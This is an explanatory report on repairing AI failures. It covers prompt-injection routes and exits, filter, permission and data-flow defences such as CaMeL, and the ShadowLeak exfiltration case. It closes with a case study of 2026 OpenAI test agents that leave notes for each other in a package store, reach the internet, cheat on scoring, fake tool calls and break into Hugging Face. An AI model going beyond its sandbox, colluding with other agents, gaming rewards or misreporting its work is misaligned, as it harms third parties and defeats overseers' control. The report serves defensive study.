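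Anthropic found a similar gap in its own testing. Before the incidents, it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5. The rates are probably inflated, because the software that runs the test is designed to provoke misbehaviour. Even so, the test revealed a serious failure that the company's standard audit of Mythos 5 had missed.

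### What a control map can show

Many companies keep a control map, which resembles a gap table but contains less information. They match each entry in a published list, such as MITRE's ATLAS or OWASP's risk categories, to the controls that address it. A control map is quick to make and gives security teams a shared vocabulary. Its blank cells are useful because a technique with no control against it is certainly a gap.

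A filled cell in the map shows only that a control exists. The office assistant's owners could list the mail filter and the model's training as controls against prompt injection, but F1 got past both. Anthropic could have listed its biological classifiers in such a map throughout the eleven months when the classifiers did not cover the contractors' traffic.

Lists of techniques also divide the problem differently than routes do. Prompt injection may be one line in the map, but F1 to F4 reach the assistant by four different routes, and a control on email does not stop injections from web pages. These lists also have no natural place for failures without an attacker, such as F8 or a contract sent to the wrong customer.

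Public records cannot show whether controls work, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, controls that hold are seldom reported. They draw no conclusions from their registry about how effective controls are, so a company has to test its own. It can turn a control map into a gap table by splitting each technique into its possible routes, adding routes that involve no attacker, and replacing each tick with a test result. When the model, the scaffold or a setting changes, the cells that depend on it go back to "untested" until someone repeats the test.

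## Choosing repairs and checking that they hold

A gap table shows where the office assistant has no working control, but several repairs could fill the same gap. After F1, in which hidden text in an email made the assistant forward a contract, the company could block that exact wording or stop the assistant from reading any outside email. Repairs differ in how many other failures they prevent and how much useful work they stop the assistant from doing.

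### From blocking an input to withdrawing a capability

These five repairs for F1 run from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Repair | Applied to F1 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block an input | The mail filter rejects the attacker's wording | The same instruction works in other words |
| Retrain the model | The developer trains the model to ignore hidden instructions | Unfamiliar instructions still work, and familiar ones work now and then |
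| Restrict permissions | The assistant can write only to colleagues and known customers | Data leaves through an image or a link |
| Redesign the data flow | Outside text can supply facts for a summary but cannot start an action | The facts are false |
| Withdraw the capability | The assistant no longer reads outside mail | Failures that need no email, such as F8 and F9, continue |

Filters are the narrowest repair because an attacker can reword a message faster than a company can list wordings to block. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering. An email written like a restructuring memo contains no suspicious phrase, and detecting it is as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI reports that filters usually miss such attacks.

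It is unclear whether better models will make retraining more effective. *AgentSys* (2026) argues that models become more susceptible to injected instructions as they get better at following instructions in general. OpenAI reports that smarter models are less vulnerable to crude commands, and that attackers have moved to subtler ones. Both can be true, since a model may learn to ignore a crude command and still act on a plausible request.

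Restricting permissions limits the damage whatever the model does. Nolan (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning, in a blog post, that giving an agent wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence it, even with safeguards in place.

Withdrawal works only if the company withdraws the right capability. Removing the email tool would have stopped the leak in F1, but the attacker could have used an image address instead, as in F5. Published frameworks seem to have overlooked withdrawal as a repair. Popchanovska and colleagues compared a taxonomy based on 13 such frameworks with news reports of what organisations did after AI incidents. They had to add a category for corrective and restrictive actions, which includes restrictions on systems and features.

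American hospitals use a comparable ranking, which sorts repairs by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The Department of Veterans Affairs developed it in 2001, modelling it on one that other industries had long used to protect workers. The ranking appears in *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement. The hospital examples below come from the guide, and the last column applies its levels to the assistant.

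| Strength | Hospital example | Similar repair for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that cannot physically connect to the wrong device | A data flow in which outside text cannot trigger an action |
| Intermediate | Computer alerts about dangerous drug combinations | A program that flags unusual recipients |
| Weaker | Warning labels, new policies, staff training | A reminder to read each message before approving it |

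Retraining a model is hard to place in this scheme, but "intermediate" is probably the fairest label. Training hospital staff is a weak repair because they forget and leave. Retraining a model avoids both problems and changes every copy at once, but it only changes how often the model obeys hidden text, and later training may undo the change.

IHI's guide rates a double check as weaker when one person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation, and as intermediate when two nurses calculate the dose independently. In an approval step, a user who approves a message that the assistant drafted is only reviewing. An independent check would work out the recipient from the user's request without reading the draft, then compare it with the recipient in the draft.

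IHI wants every review to produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. It accepts weaker actions as stopgaps and notes that training and policies are often necessary but rarely enough alone. Each action should have a deadline and be assigned to one person with the authority to act, not to a committee. If management rejects an action, it should record why so that the team can propose another. IHI justifies the ranking by citing more than 50 years of use in safety-critical industries, which is not a controlled comparison.

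### Four entries and three exits

OpenAI says an attack on an agent needs a source, a way to influence the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The office assistant has four known sources of hidden instructions: email, invitations, documents and web pages (F1 to F4). It has three known sinks that can leak data: images, links and outgoing email (F5 to F7). Any source might combine with any sink, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 possible routes.

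| Repair | Routes left |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Close the email entry | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Close the email exit | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Close both | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Control all three exits | 4 × 0 = 0 |

The company should start with the exits because there are fewer of them than entries, and ordinary code can check a destination against a list. No code can reliably tell an instruction from data inside a language model. The count of open routes is only a planning aid, because the testers have shown that each entry and each exit works but have not tried all twelve combinations. The routes also differ in risk, since the invitation worked in only 2 of 20 runs. The count of zero covers only known exits. If data can also leave in a web search query, as the grouping of F5 to F7 predicted, four routes are still open.

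Controlling how data leaves the system makes the office assistant somewhat less useful. Staff write to new customers every day, so a strict list of recipients would block legitimate mail, and confirmation requests would interrupt people. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking. A limit is sometimes less disruptive than a ban. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose software caps the refunds he can give, so that someone who deceives him gains only a little. The office assistant could likewise send replies without attachments freely and ask for confirmation only when it attaches a file for a new recipient. But the text of a reply can also be confidential, so the check would have to cover that too.

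The model still follows instructions in hidden text even when all three exits are controlled. An attacker could have it falsify a summary, delete a meeting, change a shared document or send a colleague a misleading message, none of which requires data to leave the company. The exit check also does not fix F8 or F9, because an employee who sees a confidential file is already inside the company. It has no effect on the refusals in F10 to F12. It might catch a contract addressed to the wrong customer, but not if both customers are on the approved list.

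### How often narrow patches fail

Conventional software shows what happens when companies block one attack route without fixing the cause. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, reviewed the "zero-days" (flaws exploited before a patch is public) that attackers were known to have used. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that a quarter of that year's zero-days were closely related to flaws already made public. Stone (2022) reported a higher share for the first half of 2022, and *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) gave the figure for the whole year.

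| Period | Zero-days exploited | Variants of known flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Stone distinguishes a correct patch, which stops all exploitation of the reported flaw, from a comprehensive one, which applies the fix everywhere it is needed. Many companies blocked only the path shown in the demonstration they received.

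Internet Explorer shows both kinds of failure. The browser's script engine sometimes lost track of a variable and freed memory that was still in use. Attackers exploited one such flaw in 2018 and another in September 2019. Microsoft's patch for the second was incorrect, because the original demonstration still worked. Another patch in November fixed that flaw and one variant. By January 2020, attackers were exploiting a fourth flaw of the same kind, and its trigger differed from an old one only in how the code named the variable. Google attributed all four attacks to the same group, which used the same exploitation method each time.

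These shares show that attackers regularly exploit incomplete repairs. They do not measure how often patches fail, because they leave out patches that held and attacks nobody detected. The counts are also too small to show that the problem grew between 2020 and 2022.

Some evidence also suggests that broad repairs work. Stone credits new browser defences with helping to reduce browser zero-days in 2022. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but down from 100 in 2023. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the 2025 total, a marked fall from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that the defences are working, but also note that attackers have become better at hiding.

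### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

An AI product has since gone through a similar sequence. On 18 September 2025 the security vendor Radware (2025) published details of ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The Record reported that the attack began with an ordinary-looking email containing instructions hidden in white text. When the agent read the inbox, it followed the instructions, put private data into a web address and opened that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it left no trace on the network of the user's company.

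After OpenAI's repair, ChatGPT could open a web address only exactly as given, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. On 26 September, eight days after ShadowLeak became public, Radware reported a way around this restriction. Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that data could still leak even though ChatGPT opened every address unaltered. OpenAI fixed the new flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report.

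The repair was based on the assumption that a leak requires a modified address. The root cause was wider, because a stranger's text could still control what the agent requested from the internet after reading private data. These dates and the account of the repair come mainly from Radware, which sells security products for AI agents.

In January 2026 OpenAI described a broader control. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded it on the public web. Otherwise it looks for another source or shows the user a warning. This addresses a weakness in lists of approved sites, including the one that might protect the office assistant against F5 and F6. Many reputable sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, so checking only the first address may let data through.

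The control still does not make a page's content trustworthy or stop it from misleading the agent. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, the problem is not solved, but attacks have become more complex. The post dates the control to around August 2025, before the ZombieAgent report, so its existence alone was not enough to close that route.

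### The case for a quick patch

A company that waited for a complete redesign would leave its users exposed. Stone acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw comprehensively. In 2022, Android patches sometimes took so long to reach phones that attackers could use publicly known flaws instead of zero-days. For F1, the company could respond the same day by blocking the known wording and requiring confirmation for new recipients, then build the exit check over the following weeks. The risk is that someone closes the finding after the first day, before the exit check is built.

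A quick patch can also cover more than the attack that prompted it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng, Julian Michael and colleagues studied how well defenders could block whole families of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They had a language model write many new attacks similar to each example, then used these to train a classifier that screens incoming requests. After one example of each strategy, the best method cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same kind, and by more than 15 for attacks that differed more from the examples. A 15-fold cut would lower the success rate of the story in F11, which worked in 12 of 20 runs, from 60 to 4 per cent.

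That result weakens the case against filters if engineers train them on generated variants as well as the observed attack. But a 4 per cent rate is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying, and the classifier does not make the model less willing to comply. It is best suited to causes that have no complete repair, such as narrow refusal training.

### Designs that contain injected text

Some researchers have tried to redesign the data flow so that hidden text cannot start an action even if it misleads a model. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and explains how the parts fit together.

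1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the outside text and returns values that the plan needs, such as a date or an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses these labels to allow or deny the call.

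If a user asks for a summary of the inbox, the plan is to fetch the messages, summarise them and display the result. Hidden text in a message reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot add a step that sends mail. The labels matter when the user does want something sent, as in "send the contract to the address in the supplier's last email". An attacker who controls that email can change the address without changing the plan. A policy could then block the call because the new address is not among the contract's permitted readers. CaMeL limits what an injection can do, but the quarantined model is still susceptible to it and can return a false summary.

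Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools. According to *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), it has 97 ordinary tasks across the four settings and measures both task completion and attack success. Both measures are necessary because an agent that does very little is hard to hijack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's injections. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this drop as comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

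The Progent system restricts which tool calls an agent may make. It cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, according to figures cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

A later test, *INFUSE* (2026), was much less favourable. It applied the principles of CaMeL and Progent to agents that issue shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Neither control clearly reduced attacks compared with the same agent without defences. The Progent version also cut task completion by a relative 64 to 75 per cent on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The CaMeL version reduced task completion less. Only Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, was measurably more secure.

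*INFUSE* tested its own adaptations and left out much of CaMeL's structure, so this result does not refute the claims made for the original systems. It does suggest that the benefits depend on the setting. When a tool only sends email, a policy can check the recipient, whereas a single shell command can do almost anything. A company that adopts such a design therefore has to measure security and usefulness on its own tasks.

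### Attacks the repair has not seen

Every retest should start with the original attack. Microsoft's failed Internet Explorer patch shows that this step can't be taken for granted. Passing that test shows only that the repair blocks the known attack, so testers also need to try variants that the engineers did not use to build the repair.

The testers should set these variants aside before work on the repair begins. If they write 40 hidden instructions for the office assistant, for example, they could give the engineers 20 and keep 20. But if both halves share a style, the second tests little more than the first. The test is harder if they hold back a whole family of attacks, such as all those delivered by web page or all those in languages other than English. Once the engineers have seen the results and adjusted the repair, those variants are no longer independent, and the testers need new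 ones.

Attackers also study defences and adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for the majority. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can adapt. This also applies to Meta-SecAlign's good result in *INFUSE*, which came from a grid of 400 cases. Testers should know how the repair works, have time to revise their attacks, and report how much effort they spent.

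Old attacks are still useful as regression tests, which engineers rerun after every change to check that past failures have not returned. The test set should also include ordinary tasks, since a repair that makes the assistant refuse to read email would pass every security test.

IHI separates process measures, which confirm that staff carried out an action, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked. In its example, a hospital tests a new technology meant to improve staff use of hand gel. Whether staff use the gel in 95 per cent of 100 observed encounters is a process measure, and a 20 per cent fall in infections is an outcome measure. For the office assistant, the share of outgoing messages that pass through the exit check is a process measure. The outcome measure is recurrence, the number of new findings with the same root cause. The company should count these findings per day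 of testing, because otherwise a team that stops looking will appear to have solved the problem.

### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose the testers try 60 attacks on the repaired assistant and none works. The true success rate may still be about 5 per cent. The highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is the one at which *n* independent trials would all fail 5 per cent of the time:

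(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
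| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column matters because an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. Even if no attack succeeded in 300 trials, someone who sends 100 emails might have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. This is another reason to combine a retrained model with an exit check, which limits what one successful attack can do.

It takes fewer clean trials to show that a repair had some effect than to show that the system is safe. If F2's true rate was one in ten and the repair did nothing, the chance of 60 clean trials in a row would be only about 0.2 per cent. But after 60 clean trials, the highest plausible rate is still about 5 per cent. If one of the 60 trials succeeds, that figure rises to about 8 per cent, so testers should not dismiss the success as a fluke.

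The rule applies only to the kind of trial the testers ran. Sixty runs of the same email give a limit for that email, not for prompt injection in general. Sixty different emails, run once each, are better evidence about the whole class, but the limit still applies only to the mix of emails the testers wrote. However many trials they run, they can't get a limit for an attacker who invents something outside that mix.

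### Retesting a model that recognises the test

Measuring recurrence is harder when a model can tell that it is being tested. An example is Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, each did so in roughly 30 per cent.

The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They may have learned to hold back whenever they have real doubt about that, in which case the 30 per cent figure overstates the danger. Or they may be using the same excuse as Mythos 5 and would also use it on the real internet. The replication cannot distinguish these explanations. In the earlier resampling experiments, Mythos 5's statements about simulation were a poor guide to what it would do, which is a reason not to assume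 the more reassuring explanation.

The fall to 30 per cent also does not show which repair caused it. The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, and Anthropic's suggestion that its updated training environments caused the fall is only a hypothesis, with some experimental support. The company has added the scenario to its pre-release tests, where it is useful as a regression test. Future models will still need new scenarios, because developers who know a test can end up training towards it.

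In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether AI can find such training repairs itself. Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each one, it searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested the result, then repeated the cycle. Anthropic rejected methods that reduced the model's general abilities. Depending on the failure, the best remaining method closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one.

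The study applied several of the checks that a repair needs. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the search, in simulated conversations with an adversarial tester, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The withheld benchmarks are particularly important because Claude made more than 150 attempts at the deception problem in one run, and the best of that many attempts will look good partly by luck.

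In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The most successful method used just over 2,000 training examples, built from simple templates or public data. Like *Rapid Response*, this suggests that a small number of well-chosen training examples can change behaviour in cases they don't cover.

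On deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while six experienced human researchers averaged 20 per cent. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison because the humans could not test and revise their proposals.

The automated researchers sometimes cheated, for example by obtaining the test answers or reporting only favourable results. A monitoring model found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4 per cent). Anthropic believes it caught most of them because the current model tends to mention cheating in its written reasoning, but says future models may not. An assessor who uses such a system should keep the final test where the system cannot access it.

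Anthropic lists other limits. The ten failures are narrower than those a deployed model can have, and some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. The accepted methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who adopts one of these repairs would have to repeat the withheld tests after each later round of training.

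## Case study of the 2026 breakouts from AI test environments

OpenAI repaired its test environment on 5 and 6 July 2026. Its agents were on the public internet again by 8 July, and over the next five days they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the preceding weeks in enough detail to show which causes the repair removed and which it left.

### Findings and repairs from May to July

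OpenAI trains and tests agents in isolated containers. Agents often need software packages, so the company ran an internal package store. The store was built on a product called Artifactory and could fetch packages from outside. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

The trouble began with training tasks that agents had no legitimate way to complete. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. Its attempt to get them through the store failed but left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file wrote a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let them write files, so they did not need a security flaw to do this.

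| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | A team noticed notes and forbidden internet access around this time. OpenAI mentions no repair |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the store during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill | No response that day |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to leave notes and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
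| 4 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the intrusion the next day and took the store offline |
| 5–6 July | | Engineers rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the known weak paths and limited the requests agents could make |
| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through another weakness in the store, and left notes in the names of folders instead of in files | OpenAI did not notice until 19 July |

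The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, so the repair kept them off the internet for just under 47 hours. It had some effect, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed.

Agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They used these and several flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets, and to download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure led the company to its agents. It linked this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the following day.

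### Who could see what

OpenAI has not published a CAST analysis, which would show what information each controller had and what feedback it lacked. The table below is an original CAST analysis based on the facts in OpenAI's report, and parts of the last column are inferences. The loss is unauthorised access to another company's systems, and the hazard is a test agent that can act outside its test.

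| Controller | What it controlled | What it could see | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Their own actions and requests to the store | The task, the store and other agents' notes | Confirmation that a task was impossible |
| Designers of training and tests | Tasks, scoring and running time | Scores | Which successes came from cheating, and which tasks had no solution |
| Engineers who ran the store | Credentials and outside connections | Requests from many agents under one credential | Which agent had made which request |
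| Team that noticed the notes in May | Whether to pass on the warning | Notes and forbidden internet access | A clear rule on whom to tell |
| On-call staff on 27 June | Whether to recommend stopping the run | A network scan, the notes and the test behind them | Perhaps the warning from May |
| Leaders responsible for detection and response | The company's response to the July intrusion | The damage to the store | The notes, and what contact between agents could lead to |

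The advice of 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight than it was then. ExploitGym has models attack software, so a network scan during the test may have looked like ordinary behaviour. The responders traced the alert correctly and may have found the result reassuring, although it showed that agents had begun to attack things outside the test. OpenAI has not explained why the staff thought the run could continue, or published interviews with them. This analysis therefore lacks the most important column of a CAST analysis, which explains why each action seemed reasonable at the time.

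People at OpenAI had seen the notes in May and again in June. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the notes or their significance when the company repaired the store in July. Those leaders were dealing with a break-in to one piece of software. If they had known that agents were sharing methods, they would have had a reason to keep the evaluations off until they understood why. Repairing the store would not help such information reach them the next time.

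### What the July repair left in place

OpenAI told investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that switching to a new copy of the store had erased all the old notes, according to their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| Condition before 5 July | After the repair |
|---|---|
| Shared credential | Removed from new workloads |
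| Known weak paths in the store | Blocked |
| Old notes | Erased |
| A service that agents could reach and that could itself reach the internet | Still there |
| A place where separate agents could leave messages | Still there |
| Impossible tasks | Still there |
| Habits learned in training | Still there |
| Warnings that did not reach the responsible leaders | Still there |

The habits matter because OpenAI had trained the agents while the old message board and the internet route still existed, and those agents later set up the new board. Erasing the notes could not undo what the model had learned during that period.

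The weak paths that OpenAI blocked were contributing factors but poor candidates for the root cause, because the same kind of failure returned within two days by another path. The outside connection is a better candidate on the security side. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the containers' access to the store, and it later removed the store from that environment, which closed this route regardless of other flaws in the software. Agents still had the same reasons to get out, so they might have looked for another way.

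### Rewards for cheating

OpenAI traces those reasons partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored and copied the answer. Training rewarded this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

OpenAI searched the reasoning that agents wrote during past training for more cases. Cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident, though it was mostly mild, such as finding answers on public websites or in version histories. Agents also probed their surroundings more often as one of these runs went on. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that should have stayed private, rose sharply.

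These trends fit the explanation but do not prove it. A model that becomes more capable and persistent during training might probe more often even if no one rewarded the probing. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. As with Mythos 5, separating these causes would require retraining the model without the flawed rewards. Anthropic's experiment with 80 such tasks showed only that these tasks can produce this kind of attack in a simulation.

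The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents working on these tasks may also have run for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Difficulty and running time probably reinforced each other.

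METR reports a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, who think that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That is hard to reconcile with the smaller share, 22 per cent, that no model has solved. Their estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some tasks that cannot be solved as intended by using another route. According to METR, OpenAI's scoring did not check whether an agent had used the intended weakness. If some recorded successes came from other routes, the test also overstated the skill it was meant to measure.

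### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. But METR and Redwood think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they already had the answers.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent submits a hidden piece of text. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. Hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive this check. They searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might show how the check worked.

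OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed, so they did not need the attack.

The two explanations suggest different fixes. If the agents were looking for solutions, OpenAI could make the solutions harder to find. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have stopped the attack. Clearer information about the scoring might have stopped it, but only by making it easier for the agents to cheat. Removing the impossible tasks would help under either explanation.

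METR's account of the motive is based on more specific evidence than OpenAI's, because the investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. OpenAI's account may still be true of some agents. Their first requests on 8 July were for public material related to the evaluations, and they later downloaded a private file from a similar benchmark.

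The investigators also found that contact between agents was a major cause of the attack's spread. Of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. In their reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they also cited helping their "peers" as a reason to take part. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Testing agents one at a time would miss this cause.

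### What the investigations leave out

Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. Under the agreed scope, they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI responded or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Their report therefore mostly covers the first row of the CAST table.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's planned measures would reliably address the causes. No outside body has published answers to those questions for this incident.

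The terms of access also drew criticism. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators state that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, by law if necessary. METR acknowledges that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

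The evidence has weaknesses that no change in the terms would remove. Agents faked tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators do not know why many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Something outside the agents probably ended their runs, so the fall in activity is not good evidence that a defence worked.

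The investigators also could not run the research model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to its parameters. This was a sensible precaution after the attack, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could replay the model's decisions with one factor changed, as Anthropic did with its own models.

### OpenAI's four-part plan

| Part of the plan | Main changes | Cause it addresses |
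|---|---|---|
| Security | Fewer outside connections, stronger isolation, two separate layers of network control and regular automated attacks on the defences | The route to the internet |
| Monitoring | Automated review of agents' reasoning and actions in training and tests, with staff on call day and night | Late detection |
| Alignment | Rewards that discourage misconduct, training for contact between agents and thresholds for intervening in a training run | Learned cheating and unauthorised cooperation |
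| Incident response | Fixed triggers for raising an alarm, named teams and clear authority to stop a run | Warnings that did not reach the right people |

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. An alert alone would not have been enough, because staff had received one on 27 June and investigated it. The more useful change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

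Under that rule, someone who recognises the behaviour as part of a hacking test might dismiss the alert as a false alarm and let the run continue. The incident response plan could prevent this, because it lists unauthorised contact between agents as a trigger for escalation, but OpenAI was still developing those triggers when it published the plan.

The security changes follow from OpenAI's lesson that controls must overlap and be independent. The store both supplied the agents with software and stood between them and the internet, so one flaw in it could let them reach the internet. Two layers of network control would prevent this only if a compromised service could not change both. OpenAI says it is adding controls to prevent workloads and services from changing their own network boundaries.

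The plan does not commit OpenAI to removing impossible tasks or to letting an agent abandon one without penalty. OpenAI tries to fix faulty training tasks but says the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. It could give agents a way to give up without first finding every faulty task. In Anthropic's replays, an explicit option to end the task made its research model stop every time, provided the researchers offered it early enough. OpenAI could easily test the same option in ExploitGym.

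OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often agents attack infrastructure outside their task. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower with the system prompt and scaffold from one of OpenAI's products than with the plainer prompts used in research. This suggests that instructions to stay within bounds have a large effect.

The figure is preliminary, describes how far the rate *can* fall, and comes without a baseline or number of runs. OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, its coding product, in another. The effect might also weaken over runs that last for days, since a reminder of scope became much less effective on Mythos 5 within three turns. Even so, the result raises the question of why the tests ran without such instructions. OpenAI switches off its cyber classifiers to measure a model's full ability, but telling an agent which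 systems it may attack need not hide that ability.

On 20 September, less than four weeks after the plan was published, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The security changes had evidently not closed every route out. The response was firmer than on 27 June, but it is unclear from public accounts whether the new monitoring was the reason. The alignment work also looks unfinished. A later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

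### One supplier behind incidents at four companies

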